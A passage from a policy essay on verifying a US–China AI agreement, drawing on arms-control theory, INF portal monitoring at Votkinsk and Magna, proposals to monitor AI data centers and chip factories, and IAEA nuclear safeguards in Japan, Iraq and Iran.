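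The country that is behind in AI has the opposite fear, that an agreement will lock in the current ranking. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any deal that leaves it "permanently in second place." When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged American companies to pace their work, the state newspaper China Daily called this a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. China Daily was criticizing the slowdown that inspectors would police rather than inspection itself.

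The best reply to Sacks is that much of the American lead consists of chips rather than knowledge an inspector could memorize. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a six-month lead in methods is worth only about as much as having 1.7 times the computing power. That may understate the loss from leaked methods, since methods that save computation help most where chips are scarce. The damage depends on how far Chinese companies could close the gap if they had every American method but only their own chips.

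### Access good enough to verify is good enough to spy

Daley writes that "Every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information." In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman had already worked out when this problem prevents an agreement. They begin by asking why two rivals so rarely agree to keep the same balance of power without building weapons, when doing so would save them money. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere.

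Their model has two states, a host that might arm and an inspecting party that might respond with an attack or an arms buildup. In each period they divide something worth 1. Each state values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, so lasting peace is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. The inspecting party either starts a conflict or offers a division. The host decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then secretly chooses whether to arm. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case both states learn of it. If it fails, the inspecting party detects it with probability τ, which is higher if the host has admitted inspectors.

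The host will keep its promise only if cheating doesn't pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding conflict, W is what the host could expect once armed, and V is what it gets if the agreement collapses. The left side is what the host expects to lose through exposure, and the right side is what it expects to gain by arming, minus the cost. Better monitoring raises the left side. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum acceptable level of monitoring the "transparency requirement." If spies and satellites can meet it, the two states don't need inspectors.

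Inspectors also bring home other information, which may help their government in a conflict. Let F be what the inspecting party could expect from a conflict after its people have been inside. An agreement with inspections must also satisfy what Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement:

1 + δF + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

No division can keep both states in the agreement if three values add up to more than the value of lasting peace: the value of the present period, what the inspecting state can expect if it exploits what it has learned, and what the host can expect if it shuts out inspectors and arms.

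Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.9, so peace is worth 10. Without an agreement, conflict would leave the inspecting party with 5 and the host with 3, so S is 2. An armed host could expect 8, and each attempt to arm reduces its payoff by 0.1 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. Inspectors must then catch about 56 percent of failed attempts, or somewhat more if their visits weaken the host. If what they learn raises their government's expected payoff from conflict from 5 to 5.3, the left side of the security requirement is about 9.7, and the agreement can survive. If it raises that payoff to 6, the left side is about 10.4, and the agreement fails even if the inspectors catch every attempt.

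Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors learn nothing useful except whether the host is complying, some agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring never has to be perfect. But if inspectors learn much more than that, there may be no level of access that is informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

In the cases studied, arms control agreements survived either when outsiders could see enough without inspectors or when negotiators found a form of inspection that revealed little else. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in the open, but they never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft. Civilian factories could make warplanes, so those limits would have needed inspectors, and British ministers feared that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard." For the INF Treaty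 on intermediate-range missiles, Washington first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere," then realized that it couldn't accept them on its own territory and settled for much narrower access.

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that hid his weapons programs. The same office protected him from coups, which the United States was encouraging, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had suspended the programs by 1996.

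Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most intrusive when the forbidden activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work. That describes post-training and automated AI research better than it describes a large data center. Inspectors could usually count missiles without learning how to build them, but a rival may learn how to improve its own models from the code that would prove an AI company's compliance. American companies would face this risk. China has a further worry if Coe and Vaynman are right that inspections harm a closed state more, because foreigners may also learn about its economy, officials and internal security.

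A supporter of inspections can accept the whole model but dispute the size of F. If Chinese spies already obtain most of what American companies know, as Choussat and Khoja believe, inspectors would reveal little more. Estimates of F can also change, as when Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to inspections after deciding that their military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The disagreement is therefore about how much an inspector would learn beyond what a rival's intelligence services already know.

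### A clean report can mislead

Inspectors could do their work perfectly at every declared site and find nothing while a government trained a forbidden model elsewhere. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret project. If the inspectors had no chance of catching it, a clean report should leave the estimate at 20 percent. If they had a 30 percent chance, perhaps through an interview, a clean report should lower the estimate only to about 15 percent. A president under pressure to show that the agreement works might treat the report as proof that China has no secret project, and slow American companies down.

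Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has assessed AI risks for the US government, thinks a deadly AI accident could push Trump and Xi into an emergency deal. But he says in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that "today we do not have the verification technology" to be confident that China had stopped. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that other American critics distrust Beijing itself, arguing that it has a "long history of dissembling", including on arms control. Chinese inspectors in California would face the same problem, because they couldn't rule out a secret American project in a military data center.

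A clean report can also reassure no one. In 2002 American intelligence agencies still believed that Iraq was pursuing forbidden weapons, largely because they expected it to hide them well. Governments, not technical experts, have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

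Supporters of inspection answer that nobody should rely on visits alone. Choussat and Khoja's chip count would help expose secret sites, and Coe and Vaynman's model requires only enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk. The false-confidence argument is strong if a country could train a dangerous model on a few hundred unrecorded chips, but much weaker if it would need tens of thousands. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem with undeclared sites.

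### The companies are private

Companies own most of the chips and code, and they also hold other people's information. A data center may process queries from a hospital, a bank and a foreign ministry while it trains a model. An inspector who can read its logs may see some of these queries, although the customers never agreed to the treaty. A company could also lose a commercial advantage worth billions of dollars, while everyone would share the benefit of the agreement.

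The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a US think tank, made a broader version of this argument in 2026. It describes AI as a "general-purpose enabling capability" in which rivals compete over chips, energy and talent, and it argues that arms control methods of counting and capping don't fit such an industry. Chinese companies have trade secrets too, but many publish their best models for anyone to download, so they may have less to protect.

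Private ownership also makes some inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman expect visits to civilian firms to be safer than visits to military sites, which contain more unrelated secrets, and foreign inspectors already enter private chemical plants. Whether visits to AI companies would be similarly safe depends on whether a company can show how it used its chips without revealing its customers' data. Engineers could test this on a working data center before any government signed a treaty.

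### A host can send inspectors home

Inspectors can stay only as long as the host allows. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in New START's inspections and information exchanges a year after it invaded Ukraine. Washington then had more reason than usual to want them. An AI treaty could fail at a similar moment, when one country was close to a breakthrough or had just had a serious accident.

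According to a podcast summary of the views of Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, China's conduct during COVID-19 suggests that after an accident it would "shut the door rather than share what happened." American opponents of a treaty can cite this as a reason not to rely on China to grant access, while Chinese officials have seen Washington abandon arms agreements, including the INF Treaty.

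Expelling inspectors is itself a warning to the host's rival. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host that shuts inspectors out invites an immediate response, whereas secret cheating may go unnoticed for a while. An analysis in War on the Rocks also finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. But the warning helps only if the rival can restart its own training or cut off the host's supplies before the host gains a decisive advantage. A site with 100,000 chips could repeat a leading 2024 training run in about a day, though today's largest runs take longer.

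### Oversight at home and a longer lead

Refusing foreign inspectors doesn't rule out other oversight. Six companies that signed an accord with the Trump administration have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and they aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The arrangement involves no foreign government, but it provides limited oversight. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the accord doesn't require companies to report safety problems to regulators, and that the main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

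China regulates more heavily. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), it has the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules, including mandatory registration and testing of models. But Lee and Hedlin point out that it has no specialized central agency for AI safety and divides the work among several ministries. Domestic oversight of either kind could catch a careless company, but it would do little to reassure a foreign government that suspects the regulator of helping the company hide something.

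Others would rely on a longer American lead. VOA reported that the United States and nine partners agreed in November 2026 to act together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. In Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that the lead would help even if the goal were cooperation, because Beijing would be more likely to agree if it were well behind. Salib expects resistance to any deal that makes second place permanent, and wants Washington to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. The two views are compatible only if China sees the deal as a way to stop falling further behind.

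mtslive's *America First* goes further and asks whether the United States could slow AI progress alone. If Chinese companies improve largely by training on the outputs of public American models, then holding back new American releases would slow both countries without a treaty or an inspector. mtslive calls this speculation, acknowledges that Chinese researchers have invented techniques that American companies now use, and proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model depends on American ones. The plan would also leave American companies free to keep improving their models in private, so Beijing would have no way to know whether the United States had slowed down at all.

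## What watching the gates can show: the INF Treaty at Votkinsk and Magna

Washington accepted narrower access in the INF Treaty, but the treaty still put foreign inspectors next door to a rival's missile factory. On 2 July 1988, a team of 24 Americans reached Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city of 100,000 people in the Ural Mountains, to watch a plant that assembled missiles. The same day, a Soviet team of 22 landed in Utah to watch a rocket motor plant in Magna, near Salt Lake City. Rotating teams monitored both plants for almost thirteen years. They used portal monitoring, which means watching everything that passes through a facility's gates around the clock, without free access to the interior.

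Neither government had ever let foreigners watch one of its arms plants in this way. According to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), American negotiators had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years. A 1986 agreement allowed visits to large military exercises in Europe but led to only five inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty allowed more than 340 in its first year, and the watch at the gates was the most unusual kind.

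### Why these two plants

The treaty required the two countries to destroy about 2,700 ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors could watch the host destroy the missiles it had declared, but they also needed to know that neither country was making new ones. Votkinsk was a particular concern because the plant had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile with three warheads, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed.

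The SS-20 and SS-25 were hard to tell apart from outside. Their first stages were similar, and so were their canisters and rail cars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but nobody could count them with the canister closed. The second stage was 2.87 meters long in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters long in the SS-25. To be sure that no SS-20 was leaving the plant disguised as an SS-25, the Americans had to see inside the canister or find a way to measure the 20-centimeter difference through its wall.

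No American plant raised the same doubt, but the treaty gave both sides the same rights, so the United States offered Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna. The plant had made motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile, until June 1987, and it was still making other rocket motors when the Soviet team arrived. Because of this symmetry, a Soviet complaint about conditions in Utah could become a problem for the Americans in the Urals. The two American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Magna on their trips home to see how the Soviet inspectors were getting on.

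Both sides would also lose the right to watch if, at any time after the second year, the Soviet Union went twelve months in a row without assembling the lookalike missiles that had prompted the monitoring.

### Living at the gate

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors in residence. At Votkinsk as many as 23 of them worked for a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company, because the Pentagon wanted to keep its new inspection agency small. The contractor's employees included engineers, electronics technicians, Russian linguists, physician assistants and chefs. The commander, his deputy and the treaty specialists came from the agency. In the early weeks a shift consisted of a duty officer and three inspectors.

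The Americans first lived in a city hotel 15 kilometers from the plant, and their Soviet escorts took them to each shift by bus. Within a year, Soviet builders had put up three dormitories and an office building on a compound of about 2.5 acres, some 50 yards from the plant's main exit. The treaty required the host to build the housing and the inspecting side to pay for it. The Soviet inspectors in Utah chose a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court.

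The Americans' rights covered the outside of the plant. They patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter and checked every road vehicle and rail car that came out. They could install equipment listed in the treaty, including closed-circuit television, traffic gates and infrared devices that recorded the outlines of passing vehicles. Soviet escorts attended every measurement, and each government kept an original of the monthly report.

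Outside working hours the residents had little freedom. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the Votkinsk team in 1991, wrote that they had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound. The hosts often refused, and when they agreed they sent an escort. Even so, the two sides got to know each other. The Soviet Defense Ministry had hired young women with language degrees to work at the site, and according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, at least six marriages followed. A government that posts inspectors at a rival's site for months has to expect friendships, which can make disputes easier to settle but may also make inspectors less suspicious.

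### One rail car

Soviet officials told the Americans when a rail car carrying a missile was about to leave. The car stopped on the main line beside the American compound, where inspectors measured it to see whether it was large enough to hold a banned missile. If it was, they went inside and measured the canister. Lifflander (2015), in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, remembers shimmying along one in the dark after the lights failed.

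These measurements showed that the car held a large missile, but not which type. To find out, the Americans could choose up to eight missiles a year and have the Soviets uncap the canisters, so that an inspector with a flashlight could count the stages. Opening a few canisters at random was meant to deter cheating rather than to catch every case. If, to use invented numbers, the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and one was an SS-20, eight random openings would have a one in ten chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance would be about two in three. A government might therefore get away with building a single banned missile, but it would run a serious risk of being caught if it built enough to be useful.

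CargoScan, a large X-ray machine in a building on a spur of the rail line, addressed that weakness. A cable pulled the rail car between an X-ray source and a detector, and the image showed the length and diameter of the missile's second stage without anyone opening the canister. The Americans could scan every missile that left the plant, so detection no longer depended on chance. The US government did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully working until the machine was running.

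Soviet inspectors at Magna had a simpler job because the plant no longer made anything that resembled a Pershing II. Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the gates. The Americans had to declare any vehicle carrying cargo at least as large as the missile's first stage, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across. They had to send those vehicles out along a specially built road, and the Soviets then checked the cargo with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. The Soviets could also have installed an X-ray machine but chose not to.

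### The dispute of March 1990

CargoScan arrived much later than the inspectors. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, and the two governments had to agree on how to operate it. They signed a detailed memorandum in December 1989, and American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990. The United States declared the machine ready in February.

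The Soviets disagreed, raising questions about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. Lifflander recalls that they worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what the images might reveal about its design. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) likewise reported that they wanted to be sure the machine would photograph only what it needed to establish the missile's dimensions.

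On 1 March the Soviets declared a missile and brought it out. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, and they refused. Both sides agreed to move the rail car into a building inside the American compound while their governments talked, and it stayed there under joint guard for more than a week. Two American columnists wrote that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed technicians. Lifflander, who was there, says that the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and at one point put them on the floor while the Americans tossed a foam football around. The factory owed its customer, the Defense Ministry, fines for late delivery, which the Soviets put at $27,000. They asked, half as a joke, whether the Americans would help to pay.

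On 9 March Peterson asked the Soviets to open the canister, and they did. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, as they would expect in an SS-25. The Soviets then moved the car out over American objections. Two more missiles soon left without a scan, although the inspectors measured their cars by hand.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. American and Soviet delegations went to Votkinsk, spent five days reviewing the machine's procedures, and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the measurements less useful. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles. According to Lifflander, the US government classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

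The residents did well at detecting the problem. They knew at once that the Soviets had refused a scan, they photographed the missile, and they could tell Washington exactly which checks they had and had not carried out. A team that visited a few times a year might have heard about the refusal much later, or never. The older right to open a canister also gave the Americans good evidence about the first missile while they were still arguing about the machine.

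But the inspectors had no power to hold the train. The car stayed in the building only as long as the Soviets agreed to leave it there, and when they changed their minds the Americans could only object and report. The pressure to settle the dispute quickly came from two larger arms agreements that both governments were negotiating that year. The Bush administration feared that conservative critics would use the dispute against those agreements.

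That pressure took about a month to work, which was tolerable when the issue was three missiles that inspectors had already measured. An AI treaty might not allow that long, because a large data center could complete a forbidden training run in a month, and the host would then have the model regardless of what the diplomats agreed. Resident observers at an AI facility would therefore need a rule agreed in advance, such as the requirement in MIRI's draft treaty that the operator switch off chips when monitoring can't establish what they are doing. The host could still break such a rule, but the other side could then respond to a clear violation instead of arguing about procedures.

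CargoScan came into use 22 months after the treaty took effect, even though it did one narrow job with X-rays, a technology nearly a century old, and both governments had agreed to it in writing. Until then, inspectors relied on tape measures and flashlights. The devices that researchers propose for AI data centers are newer and would record much more sensitive information, so arguments over how to operate them could easily last longer.

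### What it cost and what it found

When the United States set up its inspection agency in 1988, officials expected the whole INF mission to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. That estimate covered gate monitoring, hundreds of visits to missile bases, and escorts for Soviet inspectors in America and Western Europe. Hughes won a $1.8 million contract to run the equipment and services at Votkinsk. The location added other costs. In January 1989 the US Air Force sent ten cargo planes of furnishings and equipment to the nearest large city, where it was 38 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. An AI data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be easier to supply, but its inspectors would need much scarcer skills.

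Harahan's account of the gates, which runs to 1991, mentions no banned missile leaving either plant. He judges that, apart from the CargoScan dispute, monitoring developed as the negotiators had intended. This is limited evidence that monitoring deterred cheating, because an honest host would have produced the same record as one that expected to be caught. It does show that 30 people could keep continuous watch at a factory for years without halting production.

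Another discovery in the same month showed that gate monitoring cannot detect missiles that left a plant before the monitoring began. American officials learned in March 1990 that East Germany had secretly owned 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a banned type that the Votkinsk plant had once assembled. Moscow said that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, so it had no duty to declare or destroy them. If that was true, the inspectors at Votkinsk could not have seen them.

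### Votkinsk under START

In January 1995 the Americans at Votkinsk also began monitoring for START, the treaty on long-range weapons. According to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* (2007), a fact sheet from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that had taken over the inspections, START did not allow X-ray images. Monitors measured and looked at each canister, and they recorded a unique identifier that the Russians had marked on each SS-25 and on its successor, the SS-27. START limited how many long-range missiles each side could have, so the monitors now needed to keep track of individual missiles.

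Monitoring at the other START sites achieved little. Americans monitored a plant at Pavlograd in Ukraine for only five months in 1995. Russia had a right to monitor a missile plant in Promontory, Utah, but lost it in April 2001, after the United States had stopped making the missile it covered. INF monitoring ended at both Votkinsk and Magna on 31 May 2001, when the inspection rights expired. After that, only the United States had resident inspectors, who stayed at Votkinsk under START. START expired on 5 December 2009, ending more than 21 years of monitoring there. Its replacement, New START, allowed visits but not resident inspectors.

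START's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published online, also gave hosts more control over the choice of resident monitors than of visiting inspectors. A host could reject a visiting inspector only if that person faced criminal charges in the country or the host had previously convicted or expelled them. It could reject any resident monitor it found unacceptable. Once accepted, residents had much the same immunity as diplomats, and the host could not search their living quarters or read their papers. If an AI treaty copied the rule on rejecting residents, a host could turn away the candidates who knew most about AI.

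### A jointly watched gate at a data center

Scher and Thiergart suggest portal monitoring for AI data centers, with START's rules as their precedent. The two sides would together watch the entrances through which chips and other equipment come and go. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them. They rate the feasibility "High", meaning they know of no major technological hurdle, and expect it to take less than two years. The rating, like their other estimates, assumes exceptional political will. They rate having inspectors read a developer's code "Medium", partly because that requires much more access.

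The rating applies only to making sure that chips don't leave a data center unnoticed. Portal monitoring should be good at this. Guards could stop a truck loaded with servers, compare the serial numbers with the delivery papers and update the chip inventory for the site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical agreement that would allow advanced chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Under that rule, if 500 chips left one gate on Monday and had not reached another by the deadline, inspectors would know how many were missing and where they had last been.

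A data center would still be a much harder place to watch than a missile plant.

| | Missile plant | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| What the agreement limits | Missiles, which have to leave the plant before an army can use them | Computation, which happens inside the building |
| Smallest item that matters | A rocket stage about 3 meters long | A chip on a card about 27 centimeters long |
| Direction that matters | Out | In and out |
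| Traffic to check | Vehicles big enough to hold a rocket stage | Any vehicle, crate or bag that could hold a card |
| Other ways out | Hard to imagine for a finished missile | Network cables, for the trained model |

Hundreds of vehicles left Magna every week, but checking them was manageable because any van too small to hold a rocket stage could drive on. The same rule would not work for chips. Sixteen H100 cards, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave undeclared, would fit in a suitcase. Guards would have to search everyone's bags, or seal the servers so that nobody could remove a chip without breaking a seal.

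Legitimate traffic would also provide cover, because chips fail and technicians replace them. If 5 percent of the chips at a site with 100,000 failed each year (an invented but plausible rate), about 14 would leave the building every day as scrap or for repair. An inspector would have to confirm that each one was broken, perhaps by watching someone crush it. The operator would also be in a hurry to bring in replacements, much as the Votkinsk factory was to deliver its missiles. At $30,000 a chip, a delivery of 1,000 is worth $30 million, and the operator would lose money every day that a dispute held it at the gate.

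Even with a perfect search, inspectors would learn almost nothing about what the chips were doing. CargoScan worked because the permitted missile and the banned one had different dimensions, which a machine could measure from outside. Permitted and forbidden computing have no such outward difference. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors at the perimeter could get some clues from a data center's power use, heat and network capacity, but a company with many customers keeps its data centers busy all the time, whether or not it is doing forbidden work.

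The finished model could leave over the network instead. A link of 100 gigabits a second can carry a terabyte of weights in about 80 seconds. Scher and Thiergart say it may be desirable for both sides to monitor that traffic too, but they treat this separately from their portal rating.

Inspectors could largely check one claim about computation from outside, that the chips are off. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so even 1,000 of them running in a supposedly idle building would add more than a megawatt to its electricity use. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could probably verify a shutdown from the power draw and perhaps from thermal images, if they knew about any on-site generators. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat shutdown as the last resort when other monitoring leaves doubt, and point out that an operator can cut the power to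 a whole facility from a single point. This would be very disruptive if the building also housed ordinary computing for banks or hospitals, so a treaty that relied on this method would need AI chips to be kept in separate buildings.

The closest equivalent to Votkinsk in the AI industry may be the chip factory. Chips have to leave through a gate before anyone can use them, and few factories make them. Wasil and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring for these factories as well as for data centers. Scher and Thiergart give inspections and continuous monitoring there a "High" rating and expect them to take less than a year to arrange. As at Votkinsk, monitors would miss anything that left before they arrived, and millions of AI chips left the factories before anyone was counting. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an AI agreement to fail as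 the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

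## What counting can show: IAEA safeguards applied to AI chips

Inspectors need to know how many chips there should be before they can search for missing ones. The IAEA has had the same problem with uranium and plutonium since the 1960s. Under its safeguards system, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals, cameras and visits. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is about ten days per facility.

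### From declaration to inspection

A state that accepts full IAEA safeguards must keep accounts of its nuclear material and report to the agency how much it has, where it is and what has changed. Inspectors then check whether those accounts are correct.

Operators also have to describe their plants, including the layout, the route the material takes and the points where instruments can measure it. Inspectors then check that the plant matches the description. The IAEA calls this design information verification, and it keeps the right to do it until the operator has decommissioned the plant. A pipe missing from the drawings could carry plutonium past every measuring point, and inspectors are much more likely to spot it before the plant starts up.

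In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives the equation behind each account. Over a given period, the "material unaccounted for" is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock measured at the end. The part in brackets is the ending stock expected from the records. Say a store begins the year with 500 fuel assemblies, receives 60 and ships 40. It should end with 520. If there are only 519, either one is missing or somebody has made a mistake, and the agency has to find out which. With separate items like these, MUF should be exactly zero.

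Seals and cameras cover the time between counts. If the seal on a container is intact, an inspector usually doesn't need to measure the contents again. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", and if it is lost, inspectors have to establish again what is there.

During a visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, check a random sample of items, send material to a laboratory and review camera footage. They also have to look out for known tricks, such as an operator falsifying a shipping record, putting a dummy fuel assembly in an empty slot, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone.

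### How much, and how soon

The agency can't investigate every missing gram, so it has decided how large a loss matters. A "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for material wasted in manufacturing, so smaller amounts could explode.

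The agency also has to discover a loss in time to act on it. It estimates that a state with the right facilities could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. The "timeliness goals" in the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary loosely follow these estimates. Inspectors should detect the loss of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in used fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

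In 2001 the IAEA planned its sampling to have either a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of catching a diversion, depending on how much assurance it wanted. It usually kept the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent or less, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm.

### Rokkasho and the limits of measurement

Counting works less well when the material flows through pipes. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which is a liquid or a powder for most of its time there. The largest such plant under IAEA safeguards is at Rokkasho in northern Japan. According to a document published by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, it can process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium, or a thousand significant quantities.

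The IAEA expects the material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant to have an uncertainty of about 1 percent. At Rokkasho's full output this would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the agency accepts false alarms 5 percent of the time, it would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss only if about 230 kilograms were missing. A loss of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when nothing is missing. Calculating the balance more often helps detect a sudden theft, because less plutonium passes through in each period, but it helps much less if somebody takes a few hundred grams at a time.

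Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, say that everyone involved knew from the start that measurement alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity. The agency therefore added other evidence that the plant was running as Japan declared. It installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Inspectors planned to check the plutonium in the process about every ten days, and since 2005 they have shared an on-site laboratory with Japan, according to the country's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

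At Tokai, an older Japanese plant, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three daily shifts whenever the plant was running. Rokkasho is remote and has eight times Tokai's capacity, so the agency relied more on unattended instruments there. Ehinger and Johnson still thought the most valuable resource was "the observations of knowledgeable and well trained inspectors present in the facility." Reviewing the camera footage took inspectors a lot of time, even with software.

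Their other main lesson was to start early. At Tokai the operator had finished the plant before anyone thought hard about safeguards, and the agency spent about ten years on an improvement plan. Installing data cables in the finished plant was nearly impossible. The agency had far more time at Rokkasho, which had been under construction for nearly three decades when NucNet reported in 2020 that it had passed its safety checks. AI data centers go up much faster, so a government that expects to need seals, cameras or sensors would do well to ask for conduits and mounting points now.

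### Iraq before 1991

The worst failure of safeguards came from a secret program left out of the declared accounts, not from measurement error. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors checked what it had declared and reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had secretly been working to enrich uranium, partly at sites it had never declared.

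The IAEA responded with a plan, begun in 1993, to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to accept. States that accept it report on their uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and exports of specialized equipment and materials, and let inspectors into more places. The agency then checks whether everything it knows about the country is consistent. For example, it might question why a country was mining more uranium than its reactors could use. The agency can conclude that all the nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use only if the state has both agreements.

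The United States and China have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA applies safeguards only to selected facilities that they offer voluntarily. Its conclusions about them cover only those facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* shows. An AI agreement that required both countries to account for all their chips would therefore go further than either has accepted for its uranium and plutonium.

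### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, the IAEA knew what it wanted to inspect but lost access to it. Until June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Then Israel and the United States bombed several sites, and the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. It had last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

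Inspectors' access in Iran partly recovered and then collapsed again. In November 2025 they could visit almost all the undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, according to Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025). Since a second war began on 28 February 2026, the only facility they have visited is the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

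In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material in Iran. The agency aims to detect the loss of highly enriched uranium within one month, but 17 months had passed since the bombing started on 13 June 2025. It had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that day. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location. Iran has not let inspectors see the plant or its design plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

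Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in mid-November that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Tehran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, both of which followed IAEA findings. Governments could object to a list of chip sites on the same grounds.

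The IAEA could at least report publicly that it had lost track of the uranium. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That would settle who was to blame, but it would not restore the inspectors' access.

### How many missing chips would matter

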